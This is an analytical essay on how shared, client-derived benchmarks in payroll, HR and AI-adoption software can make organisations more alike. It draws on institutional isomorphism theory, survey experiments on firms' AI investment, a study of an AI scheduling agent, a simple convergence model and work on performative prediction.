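# How shared AI benchmarks can make the organisations they measure more alike

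## What a peer benchmark is and how it can feed back on itself

A peer benchmark is a figure or range that shows what comparable organisations do, and that an organisation uses to judge or guide its own conduct. Employers use peer benchmarks to set salaries, and hospitals use them to check what they pay for supplies. The figures once came mainly from surveys by consulting firms. Many now come from software that organisations already use for their work. The vendor holds every client's records, computes a typical value and reports it to the clients. Such a figure is a client-derived norm, because the clients that receive it also supply its data. If they move toward the norm, the next version will partly reflect the changes they made in response.

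Suppose a firm wants to hire an accountant. Someone in human resources looks up the job in a tool from the firm's payroll company, which shows the median base salary. The firm had planned to offer $6,000 less, so it raises its offer to the median. The payroll company then processes the new accountant's salary and, at the next quarterly update, includes it in the data used to calculate the median that other firms see.

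The accountant is invented, but the tool is real. Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *What's My Employee Worth?*, studied it at the largest payroll company in the United States, which served about 650,000 organisations. The tool uses machine learning to match each client's job titles to a common list, so that one firm's "warehouse handler" and another's "material handler" count as the same job. It shows the median most prominently, along with the average and several percentiles. The economists found that firms that gained access to the tool set starting pay closer to the median. Of 2,085 human resources staff who help set pay, 87.6% said they use benchmarks of some kind.

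### The four steps of the loop

The vendor collects data from its clients, computes a norm, and either shows it to the clients or applies it on their behalf. It then collects data again from the clients, which may have changed in the meantime.

ServiceNow sells software for running IT support and other internal services, and more than 2,850 customers have joined its benchmarking feature. The company's documentation, *Benchmarks overview*, describes a monthly routine. The software collects performance figures every day inside each customer's system, and a scheduled job uploads them at the start of the following month for ServiceNow to aggregate. By the 21st, with the next month's data collection already under way, each customer has its own results, the global results, its percentile ranking and a list of suggested changes that might improve its scores.

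A complete data path does not guarantee feedback, because clients can ignore the norm or consult several. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 72.3% of respondents used more than one source of pay data, and only 36.6% used benchmarks for every new hire. Feedback is also weaker when fewer of the organisations behind a norm see it. The payroll company computed its medians from all its clients, but only subscribers to its cloud services could get the tool. The medians therefore included records from firms that had never seen them, which diluted the effect of any changes subscribers made in response.

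Other vendors give benchmarks to the same customers whose data goes into them. BambooHR, which makes human resources software, includes every customer's data unless the customer opts out and loses the feature. Workday's clients also contribute data, with identifying details removed, "in exchange for benchmarks" (*See how your organization measures up*). Microsoft asks clients of Viva Glint, its employee survey product, to accept a consent form that covers benchmarks for participating customers, "including your organization". In *What's New with Viva Glint Benchmarks?*, Craig Ramsay of Microsoft (2025) put the pool at more than 700 customers and noted that the benchmarks have used only client data since 2021. This arrangement is reasonable because a benchmark needs contributors, but it also means that almost nothing from outside the client base helps set the norm.

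### How the tools choose peers

A norm depends on which companies count as comparable. For companies in the United States, BambooHR uses AI to sort its customers by size, industry and local labour market, and builds a peer group from a weighted average of the three. Customers elsewhere set their own filters. The comparisons include staff turnover, age profile and wellbeing.

Microsoft applies a similar idea to the use of AI itself. Zach Miners (2025), in *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard*, announced a display that compares a firm's percentage of active users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with the top 10% and top 25% of "companies like yours". Pay data have tighter rules because of competition law. Payscale's brochure *Peer for HR Source* describes a pay database that refreshes nightly but excludes data less than 90 days old and blocks any comparison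 in which one company supplies half the data.

| Tool | Who picks the peers | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tool in the study by Cullen and colleagues | Client, by industry, state and other filters | 5 firms and 10 employees |
| ServiceNow | Client, by industry, number of users or region | 20 participants; smaller categories go into "Other" |
| BambooHR | AI (United States only) or client | 5 companies |
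| Copilot Dashboard, as Miners describes it | Microsoft, by industry, size and headquarters region | 20 companies |
| Payscale | Client, by filters or by company name | 5 companies besides the client |

These minimums protect anonymity but do little to limit feedback. In a group of five, the median of a company-level measure is the middle company's figure. If three of the five adjusted to the last norm, the next one depends mostly on their adjustments. In a pool of thousands, no single client has much effect on the norm, and it feeds back on itself only if a large share of clients respond.

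### How much the tool decides

Some tools, including the payroll tool, BambooHR's reports and the Copilot Dashboard, only display a norm. The data path is complete, but a person still has to read the figure and choose to act on it, so the strength of the loop depends on habit and company policy. For example, a firm with a standing rule to pay the median has in effect automated that choice.

Other tools recommend an action. ServiceNow makes monthly suggestions, for example, and some software proposes a rent for each flat in a landlord's building. The client can still refuse, but accepting takes less effort than working out how to respond to a number alone. The vendor's method also shapes the client's response as well as its target.

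A tool that acts on its users' behalf can change the behaviour it learns from without anyone having to follow its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi describe an agent that scheduled meetings for its users. Its developers said it learned from all users' meetings together, although users would have preferred it to learn their own habits. People who were not in sales found their calendars filling up like a salesperson's. Salespeople made up a significant part of the customer base, which is consistent with the agent spreading the majority's pattern. But the developers had also built it to schedule as many meetings as possible, and interviews with fifteen users cannot separate the two causes.

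General language models, the systems behind chatbots, only partly form a feedback loop. A manager who asks one for a sensible bonus scheme gets an answer shaped by the developer's training text, most of which has nothing to do with the developer's clients. The firm's eventual scheme feeds back only if it leaves traces in text that a developer later collects. Such return paths exist. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that the outputs of one AI system increasingly serve as inputs or training data for another, and that the result is hard to trace to its source. Even without a loop, a language model can make its users more alike by giving thousands of them the same advice. A loop also makes the target shift in response to the people trying to meet it.

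### Three claims that need separate evidence

Dispersion is how widely organisations are spread around the benchmark or the average. If five employers pay a receptionist $34,000, $37,000, $40,000, $43,000 and $46,000, the median is $40,000 and the average distance from it is $3,600, or 9%. Convergence is a fall in dispersion over time. If the same five pay $37,000, $38,500, $40,000, $41,500 and $43,000 a year later, the average distance has halved to 4.5%. The median hasn't moved, so anyone who watched only the benchmark would have missed the change. Ramsay reports that about half of Viva Glint's benchmark scores stayed flat from 2024 to 2025 and the rest moved by a point, but for the same reason, this doesn't show whether the clients grew more alike.

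Sociologists call the tendency of organisations to become more alike institutional isomorphism, and trace it to rules, imitation and shared professional training. Software is another cause. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share data or models, as when a dozen banks screen loan applicants with one vendor's credit model. Correlated failure means that several organisations err on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than they would if their errors were independent. For example, all twelve banks might turn away the same creditworthy freelancers because the model handles irregular income badly. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole sector or market stops working. If most insurers in a region underprice flood cover in the same way, one bad season could ruin them together and leave households with no one to buy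 cover from.

Writing about shared algorithms often slides from one of these ideas to the next. At least three claims are in play.

To show that a tool makes organisations more similar, a researcher has to measure how much they vary before and after they start using it, and compare them with similar organisations that do not use it. The comparison group is needed because a new minimum wage or a recession can narrow everyone's pay at once. Cullen and colleagues made such a comparison. Endacott and Leonardi offer an argument, illustrated with the calendars of individual users, most of them in small businesses.

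The claim that similar organisations make the same errors can only be tested where each case has a right answer, and a salary offer may not have one. Similarity and shared error also don't always occur together. Hospitals that all adopt the same effective hygiene routine become more alike and make fewer mistakes. Two lenders with very different approval rates can still misjudge the same applicants if both buy the same faulty data.

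Organisations can make the same errors without endangering the system they belong to. A thousand employers could all set the salary for the same junior post too low and suffer nothing worse than some slow recruitment. The danger to a system depends on how large the losses are, whether they arrive together, and whether anyone unaffected can take over the work. A measure of how alike the organisations are captures none of this. Hopkins and colleagues classify the harms of AI supply chains by their consequences for individuals, organisations and systems, and list homogenization among the mechanisms. Their classification does not establish how often a harm at one level grows into a harm at the next.

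### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are often meant to make organisations more alike, which is a good aim when the differences exist only because nobody knew better. *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2016) studied hospitals that gained access to a database of what other hospitals paid for supplies. This benchmark was also built from clients' own data. According to the Leonard Davis Institute, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, members could see one another's monthly submissions of prices and quantities, and new members had to submit their own figures for the past twelve months. For coronary stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, prices fell mainly at hospitals that had been paying relatively high prices. Across the products that doctors choose by brand, savings averaged 3.9% where a hospital had been buying a lot at a high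 price, compared with 1.6% for commodities. A given brand of stent is the same device in every hospital, so little is lost when hospitals pay more similar prices for it.

Benchmarks can also spread good practice. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review of 292 randomised trials, covers schemes that measure health professionals' work, compare it with a standard and report the result back to them. The share of cases handled in the desired way rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points, with a median gain of 2.7, though many of the schemes also included training or reminders. Comparison with top performers or a set benchmark was associated with larger gains, while the reviewers found no significant effect from comparison with the average of all peers. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis across very different trials, so it is weak evidence that comparison with the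 average is useless. Still, this comparison has the least evidence of benefit and is the most likely to draw everyone toward the middle.

Some practitioners take the opposite view. In his City AM column *Benchmarking has become circular*, the investment commentator Joachim Klement calls benchmarking a company against its peers "the quickest path to mediocrity" and describes an organisation that copied its peers on a consultant's advice and lost what its customers had valued. His evidence about companies is anecdotal; the data in the column compare the holdings of investment funds. His company examples also differ from the hospital ones because a prescription can be checked against medical evidence, whatever other doctors prescribe, while a company's strategy, staffing pattern or typical salary has no comparable outside check. In these matters the norm amounts to what other companies happen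 to be doing, and some of them are doing it because of an earlier norm.

The benefit may also come early. An employer that doesn't know what accountants earn learns most of what it needs the first time it looks. Microsoft similarly advises Viva Glint clients that global benchmarks give a useful first comparison, but that a company's own trend is more useful in later surveys. In the Cochrane review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to the reviewers' expectations. Later updates still provide some new information because prices and wages change. But once most clients have learned what they didn't know, a growing share of the new information in each update may be their reactions to earlier ones.

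## Why organisations copy one another, and what changes when software does it

An employer that already knows what accountants earn may keep following the median each quarter, even though it has little to learn from it. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered an explanation for such behaviour in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), which asked why organisations are so similar. Earlier scholars had mostly seen bureaucracy as a practical response to size and complicated technology. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the main pressure had moved from market competition to the state and the professions. They also argued that when managers try to change their own organisations for sensible reasons, their separate efforts make the organisations more alike.

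### Three routes to similarity

DiMaggio and Powell studied organisational fields. A field consists of organisations that produce similar things, plus their main suppliers, customers and regulators. A hospital's field includes other hospitals, insurers, drug manufacturers and the health ministry, so a hospital with no rival for a hundred miles still faces many of the same pressures as city hospitals.

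Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, explain why this unit has to be wider than an industry. Competition alone can make firms similar, because features that cut waste or lower costs tend to spread among rivals. In institutional isomorphism, by contrast, features spread because they make an organisation look proper to people whose support it needs, and many of those people work outside its industry.

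Coercive pressure comes from the law, cultural expectations and organisations that control something others need. For example, a bank might ask borrowers what share of revenue they spend on staff, and question any firm outside the usual range. A borrower may then move into that range without believing that the change suits its business.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty: when managers cannot tell which methods produce which results, copying an organisation that looks successful is an easy way to avoid a mistake they would have to explain. Some of this copying is unintentional, as when employees change jobs and bring their old employer's habits along. It can also be deliberate, and Heugens and Lander give the example of a manager who hires consultants to benchmark the firm against its competitors.

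Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who took the same degrees and attend the same trade association meetings pick up the same ideas of good practice, and professional recognition gives them a reason to follow them. A human resources manager who learned that a responsible employer pays the median will aim for it even when nobody outside the firm asks for it.

DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that organisations would grow alike fastest in fields where they depend on a few sources of money or supplies, and in fields where managers share their training. They expected imitation to be strongest where the technology is uncertain or the goals are ambiguous. For example, it is harder for a university department to tell whether it teaches well than for a bottling plant to count its broken bottles, so the theory predicts that the department will pay more attention to what its peers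 do.

A single salary benchmark can influence firms through all three routes, and the route affects how long a firm keeps following it. A firm that copied because it was unsure should need the median salary less as it gains experience. A firm that answers to a bank, or whose managers regard paying the median as correct practice, has a reason to follow every update.

### What firms go by when they copy

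A firm can copy what many others do, what large or successful firms do, or what seems to have worked. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, called these frequency, trait and outcome imitation. They tested for all three in how firms chose investment banks to advise them on buying other companies, using 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Each kind of imitation occurred independently of the others, but the results of a bank's earlier deals influenced the choice only when they were hard to miss.

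When a deal was uncertain, the acquirers gave more weight to the number of firms using a bank and less to technical evidence, such as the premium that buyers had paid. A Stanford University news release gives the example of a target company whose value was hard to determine. The pattern fits DiMaggio and Powell's prediction about imitation under uncertainty.

The effect of uncertainty on outcome imitation is less settled. According to the release, uncertainty weakened firms' ability to learn from others' results. The working paper found only that uncertainty did not strengthen outcome imitation, but Haunschild and Miner's published abstract reports that uncertainty strengthened some outcome imitation.

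Most peer benchmarks show how common a practice is. A median salary, for example, shows what firms typically pay, but not whether the firms that paid it hired good people or kept them. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard singles out the top 10% of similar firms, but it ranks them by how many staff use the product, not by what those staff achieve with it. If uncertain managers copy what is common, and the vendor supplies little other information, a benchmark will tend to encourage the kind of copying that has least to do with results.

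The company may have chosen a popular bank without imitating anyone. Its lawyers may have recommended the bank, which would be a normative influence, or a lender may have insisted on it, which would be a coercive one. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's paper, and argued in 1999 that these researchers favoured the mimetic explanation even where their measures fitted coercion or professional norms just as well.

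A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many studies, so it can show whether a pattern holds beyond one decision. Heugens and Lander reported their meta-analysis of this branch of sociology twice. In the 2007 draft, they found strong support for mimetic pressure and mixed support for coercive and normative pressure. The published version, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (2009), concluded that social structure influences organisations only weakly. Both findings may be true, since many studies can agree on a small effect. A weak average effect also leaves plenty of room for managers' own choices, so a benchmark will not necessarily influence every organisation.

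The two versions also differ on what organisations gain by conforming. In the draft, they gained symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, but no substantive ones, such as a higher stock market value. In the published version, they gained both. A finding that changed this much between versions is weak evidence for advising a firm to conform.

David Deephouse's 1999 study of commercial banks found that banks that differed moderately from their competitors did better than those that were very similar or very different. A bank that is too unusual can lose the confidence of customers and regulators, while one that is just like the others has to compete with all of them for the same business. If the same holds in other industries, the median is a poor target for a firm's strategy, though a firm could still use it to notice when it has moved far from the others.

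### Law schools and a ranking they resent

Organisations also change to suit measures they did not choose and do not trust. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder have gathered qualitative evidence on rankings since 2003, according to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa. They concentrated on law schools, a fairly small group.

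The 2007 paper *Rankings and Reactivity* concerns reactivity, people's tendency to change what they do because someone is measuring it. The paper identifies two mechanisms behind reactivity, commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy, according to ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*

Commensuration means putting different qualities on one scale. A law school that trains public defenders for rural counties and one that trains corporate lawyers might be ranked 60th and 61st. Each then has a reason to improve whatever the ranking counts. Entering students' test scores count, so a school can improve its figures by moving scholarship money from students who need it to applicants who score well. If many schools do this, their scholarship policies become more alike.

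Rankings can also make schools less alike through a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school slips several places for a trivial reason, some strong applicants may go elsewhere, which lowers the school's scores and keeps it down in the next ranking. Two schools that were almost identical may end up with very different applicants and scores, even if the ranking makes their methods more alike. A researcher who claims that rankings make schools converge therefore has to specify the measure.

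The law schools' response doesn't look like imitation under uncertainty. Most educators criticise the ranking's methods and resent its influence, according to Contexts' *Rating the Rankings*, yet a new list sets off reactions ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. When Sauder and Espeland published a further study, Sauder said that rankings "both seduce and coerce law schools into compliance" (*Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds*, Spokane Journal of Business, 2009).

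This evidence shows clearly how a measure changes an organisation, but it gives no estimate of how much more alike the schools became. Law school rankings are also public, and applicants turn away from schools that rank badly. An employer can more safely ignore a salary benchmark, because usually only the employer sees it.

### Copying, or reacting to the same conditions

Two supermarkets that install self-service tills in the same year may have copied one another, or they may both have faced rising wages. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) describe this ambiguity as the main obstacle to measuring imitation. When competitors adopt the same technology, a researcher can seldom tell whether they influenced each other or responded to a shared shock.

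To solve this problem, the economists ran an experiment in the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms. They asked managers what share of similar companies used artificial intelligence or robots, then gave the actual figure to a randomly chosen half of the firms. They then asked all the firms what they expected competitors to do and what they planned to do themselves. Wages, subsidies and fashions affected both halves alike, so a difference in plans has to come from the information. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission.

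| | Italy | Twelve EU countries |
|---|---|---|
| When | February to May 2025 | Survey for the last quarter of 2025 |
| Firms analysed | About 3,080 | 3,316 |
| Information given to half the firms | Share of similar firms with AI or robots, or about to have them | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy |
| Average underestimate beforehand | 24.6 percentage points | 14 points at home, 7 points abroad |
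| Plans without the information | 37.6% of firms intend to use robots by 2027 | 8.33% of investment to go to AI over the next year |
| Plans with the information | 44.3% | 10.13% |

In the twelve-country experiment, the information raised the planned share of investment in AI by more than a fifth. The increase was concentrated among firms that had underestimated their competitors the most, as one would expect if the information caused it. When firms updated their expectations, they gave the new figure about one-third of the weight and their own earlier guess about two-thirds.

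Baumann and colleagues used random differences in firms' beliefs to estimate the effects of domestic and foreign peers separately. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment into AI. Beliefs about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no statistically significant effect. A vendor that changes a client's comparison group from the whole world to its home country might therefore change how strongly the client responds, even if the reported figure stays the same.

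The peer figures in this experiment closely resembled a client-derived norm. The economists calculated them from an earlier round of the same survey, after sorting firms into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The groups averaged 56 respondents, and the smallest had three. But nobody repeated the process by recalculating the figures from the firms' new plans and sending them back to the firms.

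Why the firms responded is less clear. They may have feared falling behind, or reasoned that competitors who invest in AI know something about its value. The twelve-country results favour fear of falling behind, because firms reacted more strongly in markets not dominated by a few companies. In Italy the estimates pointed the other way but were too imprecise to settle the matter, and the information affected firms even where competition was weak. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning from competitors must play some part.

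A firm's motive for copying matters when a benchmark measures firms that followed its earlier editions. A firm that copies to learn treats each competitor's decision as a separate judgement about the technology. If those competitors were following last year's benchmark, their decisions reflect less independent judgement than the firm assumes.

The experiments give mixed support to the prediction that uncertainty strengthens imitation. In Italy, firms clearly changed their plans only for robots, the older and better understood technology. The estimated effect was 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and slightly below zero for generative AI, though the data do not rule out increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points respectively. In the twelve-country experiment, firms did respond when the technology was AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that managers feel less urgency when competitors are only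 trying a technology out.

Both experiments recorded firms' plans shortly after the firms heard the figure. Some managers may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, though it is hard to see why they would have done so for robots and not for AI. Baumann and colleagues also left out about 1,750 of the 5,067 participating firms because they had skipped at least one key question. A rise in average investment also does not show convergence, since dispersion would grow if the firms that raised their plans were already ahead of the rest.

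### How software can copy without anyone deciding to

In all these cases, someone inside an organisation reacts to something outside it: a lender, a successful rival, a ranking or a figure in a survey. Endacott and Leonardi call such processes exogenous. They propose another way organisations become alike, endogenous isomorphism, in which a tool inside the organisation makes decisions for it using patterns from all the tool's users.

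A vendor first pools its customers' records, because one user rarely produces enough data to train a system well and the product has to suit many customers. The system then finds patterns that hold across the pool. Habits that many users share show up more strongly in this data than habits peculiar to one firm.

The developers then optimise the system for an outcome they consider good, such as a booked meeting or a closed sale. The system selects the action most likely to produce that outcome across users, then takes that action for a particular client. A practice that worked in one kind of organisation can therefore enter another where nobody would have chosen it.

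Endacott and Leonardi illustrate this with email software that suggests how to finish a sentence, an example from Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020). Someone types "I hope" and the program suggests "this finds you well", because that is how people usually finish the sentence. The writer may have meant to say "you're staying safe". If enough people accept the suggestion, their emails become more alike, although none of them intended this. The writer can still reject the suggestion, but loses that chance when a tool sends messages on its own.

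No one at the client has to know what other organisations do, or want to resemble them, and the client may not even know which organisations are in the data. A manager who copies usually picks an organisation that seems relevant, such as a respected rival, whereas an autonomous tool may draw on whoever else bought the product. Some products learn from a narrower range of data. Endacott and Leonardi expect software for predicting crime, for example, to learn mainly from police data, while a scheduling tool learns from many kinds of office work.

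Software that acts also makes an old way of resisting pressure harder. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that sociologists have long claimed that organisations separate their formal structure from their actual work. For example, a firm can write the diversity policy its investors expect and go on hiring as before. When software does the hiring, the practice itself changes, regardless of the written policy.

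This similarity could be useful if the tool spreads a practice that the data support. Endacott and Leonardi worry more about lost variety, because organisations need to try different things to learn. Other researchers have explored this problem by simulating firms that draw on a shared stock of practices.

Organisations can also become more alike by adapting to an outside algorithm that they don't control. Robyn Caplan and danah boyd (2018) analysed how organisations change their practices to suit the algorithms behind Facebook's news feed in *Isomorphism through algorithms*, which Endacott and Leonardi discuss. A newspaper might rewrite its headlines, for instance, so that the feed will show them to more readers. Its editors decide how to adapt, and they usually know that they are doing so. This is close to coercive isomorphism, since the newspaper depends on Facebook for part of its audience.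 With endogenous isomorphism, a tool the editors had bought would write the headlines from patterns in other clients' work, so the editors would not have to adapt anything.

### The scheduling assistant

Endacott and Leonardi studied a scheduling agent from a company they call Time Wizards. The agent, named Liz or Leo, negotiated meeting times in ordinary language with the user's colleagues and with people outside the organisation. The researchers interviewed five of the company's developers and fifteen users, thirteen of them again six to nine months later.

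The developers described both aggregation and optimisation. One of the founders said that a single person's inbox was "too sparse of a dataset" to learn much from. The lead data scientist said that after a million meetings, the company could narrow what people typically want to say at a given point to about twenty possibilities. The founder added that the company could then see which turns of a conversation tended to end in success, and steer the agent toward them.

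Users noticed the effects on their working days. Joe, who ran a small consultancy for the legal field, said the agent's default was to book the earliest time both people had free. It once booked a meeting for Nathan, another consultant, when he was travelling between appointments. Bradley, who worked at a start-up, had spent much of his time alone on creative work, but after he began using Leo he had "more external meetings, more meetings with new people". Benjamin, who managed partnerships for a government body, ended up in meetings he would not have arranged, with hardly a break to eat.

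Joe and Bob, a business consultant, both said the agent would best suit a recruiter or a salesperson, who holds many meetings of similar length. Bob's own work had shifted to putting together partnerships with several peers, and those meetings don't fit a standard slot.

These accounts make the mechanism believable but are weak evidence that it makes organisations converge. They rest on what users remembered and perceived, and there was no comparison group of similar people who arranged their own meetings. The second round of interviews helps show that people were not just describing their first weeks with an unfamiliar product, but it cannot make up for the missing comparison.

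The interviews also cannot show whether the calendars filled up because of aggregation or because the developers wanted the agent to book as many meetings as possible. A change in the customer base would help distinguish the two explanations. If thousands of novelists signed up and the agent began to leave mornings free, aggregation would be affecting its behaviour. If it kept filling every gap, the developers' goal would be the more likely cause. Only aggregation creates a feedback loop, because the developers' goal stays the same however users behave.

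People could push back against the agent's scheduling. Benjamin, for example, learned to reserve time for his own work before the agent gave it to others. Endacott and Leonardi see this as a possible benefit, because a tool that schedules badly can make people notice how they prefer to work. People's ability to push back also limits the theory, which is most persuasive where clients do not realise what the tool is changing. A slightly different way of ranking job applicants could go unnoticed for years, whereas an unwanted meeting appears on the calendar the same day.

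Endacott and Leonardi themselves question whether this is institutional isomorphism at all. It may be what critics call "mere spread", in which a practice turns up in more places without anyone coming to see it as proper. Their interviews partly support this doubt, because several users disliked the full calendars and none of those quoted defended them as the right way to work. Boxenbaum's account of the field suggests how to separate the two ideas. Many researchers treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion, the spread of a practice, but later work returned to the original view that diffusion comes first and isomorphism may or may not follow.

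The label makes little difference to measuring convergence, since calendars that grow more alike have converged whatever their users think of them. It matters more for how long the similarity lasts, which a client could test by cancelling the subscription. If staff went back to their old calendars within a few weeks, the software had only been spreading a practice. If they kept booking meetings back to back because colleagues had come to expect it, the practice would have become an institution in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, and removing the tool would no longer undo it.

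## How the loop behaves when the norm is recomputed from its users

The survey experiments in Italy and the wider EU covered a single round. A norm computed from clients' data is sent back to them every month or quarter, and each update reflects their reactions to earlier ones. The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what many rounds might do.

### Companies that move toward the average

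Suppose accounting software tells each client how many days the average client takes to pay its suppliers. At the start, the average is 60 days and the standard deviation is 20 days, so roughly two-thirds of the companies take between 40 and 80 days. Each quarter, every company moves a share L of the way toward the average. If L is 0.25, a company that takes 100 days moves to 90. Chance events, such as a disputed invoice or a manager on leave, then push each company's figure up or down.

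Each company's distance from the average shrinks to 1 − L times what it was, and then the noise adds some dispersion back. The sum is easiest in terms of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

new variance = (1 − L)² × old variance + noise variance

The starting variance is 400. If L is 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 days, the next variance is 0.5625 × 400 + 25 = 250, which is a standard deviation of 15.8 days. The standard deviation falls to 12.9 and then 10.9 days over the next two quarters, and eventually settles near 7.6. At that level the noise adds as much variance each quarter as the copying removes, so the companies become much more alike but never identical.

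The final standard deviation equals the noise divided by √(L(2 − L)). The starting dispersion does not affect it, because repeated copying gradually removes that dispersion.

| Share of the gap closed each quarter (L) | Noise (days) | Final standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 22.7 |

In the last row, dispersion grows from 20 days to 22.7 even though every company copies. Companies with the same noise and no benchmark would have reached a standard deviation of about 51 days after ten quarters, so the benchmark kept its users more alike than they would otherwise have been. Someone who looked only at the software's clients would miss this effect, because their dispersion still grew.

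The average itself hardly moves in this model, because companies above it come down while companies below it go up.

### When everyone aims a little above the average

Now suppose each company wants to pay slightly later than its peers to keep its cash for longer, so it moves toward a target k days above the average. The average then rises by L × k each quarter. With L at 0.25 and k at 4 days, the average rises by one day a quarter, from 60 days to 64 in a year. Critics of executive pay describe a similar ratchet among boards that all want to pay a bit more than the median.

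Recomputing the norm doesn't change how dispersion evolves, because it shifts every organisation's target by the same amount. A benchmark can therefore produce either convergence or drift alone.

The drift has no limit if the norm comes only from companies that follow it, but it stops if the vendor also counts companies that never see the norm and keep their old habits. If followers make up a share p of the pool, they end up k/(1 − p) days above the rest. If k is 4 days, the gap is 8 days when half the pool follows the norm and 40 days when nine-tenths do. The payroll company that Cullen and colleagues studied had this kind of limit on drift, because its medians included firms without access to the tool.

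*Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2023) makes a similar division, deriving the conditions for a feedback loop from how closely users adhere to a system's predictions and how much they use the system. These correspond roughly to L and p in the averaging model. A vendor could know p from its subscription records, but it would have to study its clients' behaviour to learn L.

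### When companies have reasons to differ

So far, only chance has kept the companies different from one another. In practice, a supermarket sells most of its stock for cash within days, while a builder waits months for its own customers to pay. Suppose 30 days would suit the supermarket and 90 days the builder, and that each quarter a company also moves a share A of the way toward the figure that suits it. A is large if a company soon notices that a policy is hurting it, and small if the harm is slow or hard to trace.

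Once the two pulls balance, a share A/(L + A) of the real differences remains. If both pulls are 0.25, half remains, and the supermarket settles at 45 days and the builder at 75. If A is only 0.05 and L is still 0.25, one-sixth remains, and they settle at 55 and 65. Noise adds some variation unrelated to what either business needs, so the companies can still look varied after most of the useful variety has gone.

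A weak pull toward what suits each company also magnifies mistakes in the norm. Suppose the software starts its count on the wrong date and reports an average that is b days too high every quarter. The clients move up toward it, then the vendor recomputes the average from their higher figures and adds the same error again. The shift stops growing at (L/A) × b, where the pull of the companies' own interests balances the effect of the error. With an error of 2 days and L at 0.25, the final shift is 2 days if A is 0.25 and 10 days if A is 0.05.

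The vendor would not find the mistake by comparing clients with one another, because they have all moved together. It would need a figure from outside the loop, such as payment times at companies that do not use the software. A mistake made in only one quarter is less serious. The shift it causes fades by a share A each quarter, so half remains after about three and a half years if A is 0.05, and all of it remains if A is zero.

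### Separate peer groups and small ones

Many tools compare a company only with others of its size or industry. In the version of the model without A, each peer group converges on its own average, and the gaps between groups remain. If two equal groups have averages 12 days above and 12 days below the overall average, and a standard deviation of 16 days within each, overall dispersion starts at 20 days, as before. With L at 0.25 and noise of 5 days, it settles at about 14.2 days, compared with 7.6 days for a single group. Overlapping groups preserve less variety, because a company that belongs to both carries the influence of one into the other.

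A small group's norm also drifts by chance. Random rises and falls among companies nearly cancel in a large pool, but less so in a small one. In a group of five, the minimum size in several tools, noise alone moves the average by about 2.2 days a quarter. After 20 quarters, the average would typically be about 10 days from where it started, and all five companies would have moved with it. In a pool of 10,000, the average would typically move only about 0.2 days over the same period. Small peer groups may therefore preserve differences between groups while each group drifts in an arbitrary direction.

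### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study a more general version of this loop called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts once people act on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

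A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital forecasts. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital may lead to extra care that keeps the patient at home. A norm that clients move toward is self-fulfilling, like the first forecast.

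Central to this work is the distribution map, which gives, for every model a developer might deploy, the data that would appear after people reacted to that model. In the payment example, the map would take a reported norm of 60 days and return the full distribution of payment times that followed. Developers seldom know the map in advance, so they retrain. They release a model, collect the resulting data and fit a new model to them. A vendor that recomputes an average every quarter is doing a simple form of retraining.

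A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once people had reacted to that model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that stability is easier to verify. A developer can check it by testing one model against the data it brings about, but to confirm that a model is optimal, they have to know how people would have reacted to every alternative.

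Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones using a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. To illustrate their formulas, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when left alone, and each percentage point the forecast adds above 50% raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75%, because it produces a true chance of exactly 75%. The optimal forecast, measured by squared error, is about 83%, although the true chance is then only about 77%. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the overstatement adds.

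"Optimal" here refers only to the size of the prediction error. Neither kind of model has to be good for the people it describes. If all employers follow a pay norm, it can match exactly what they pay and still leave them with too few applicants.

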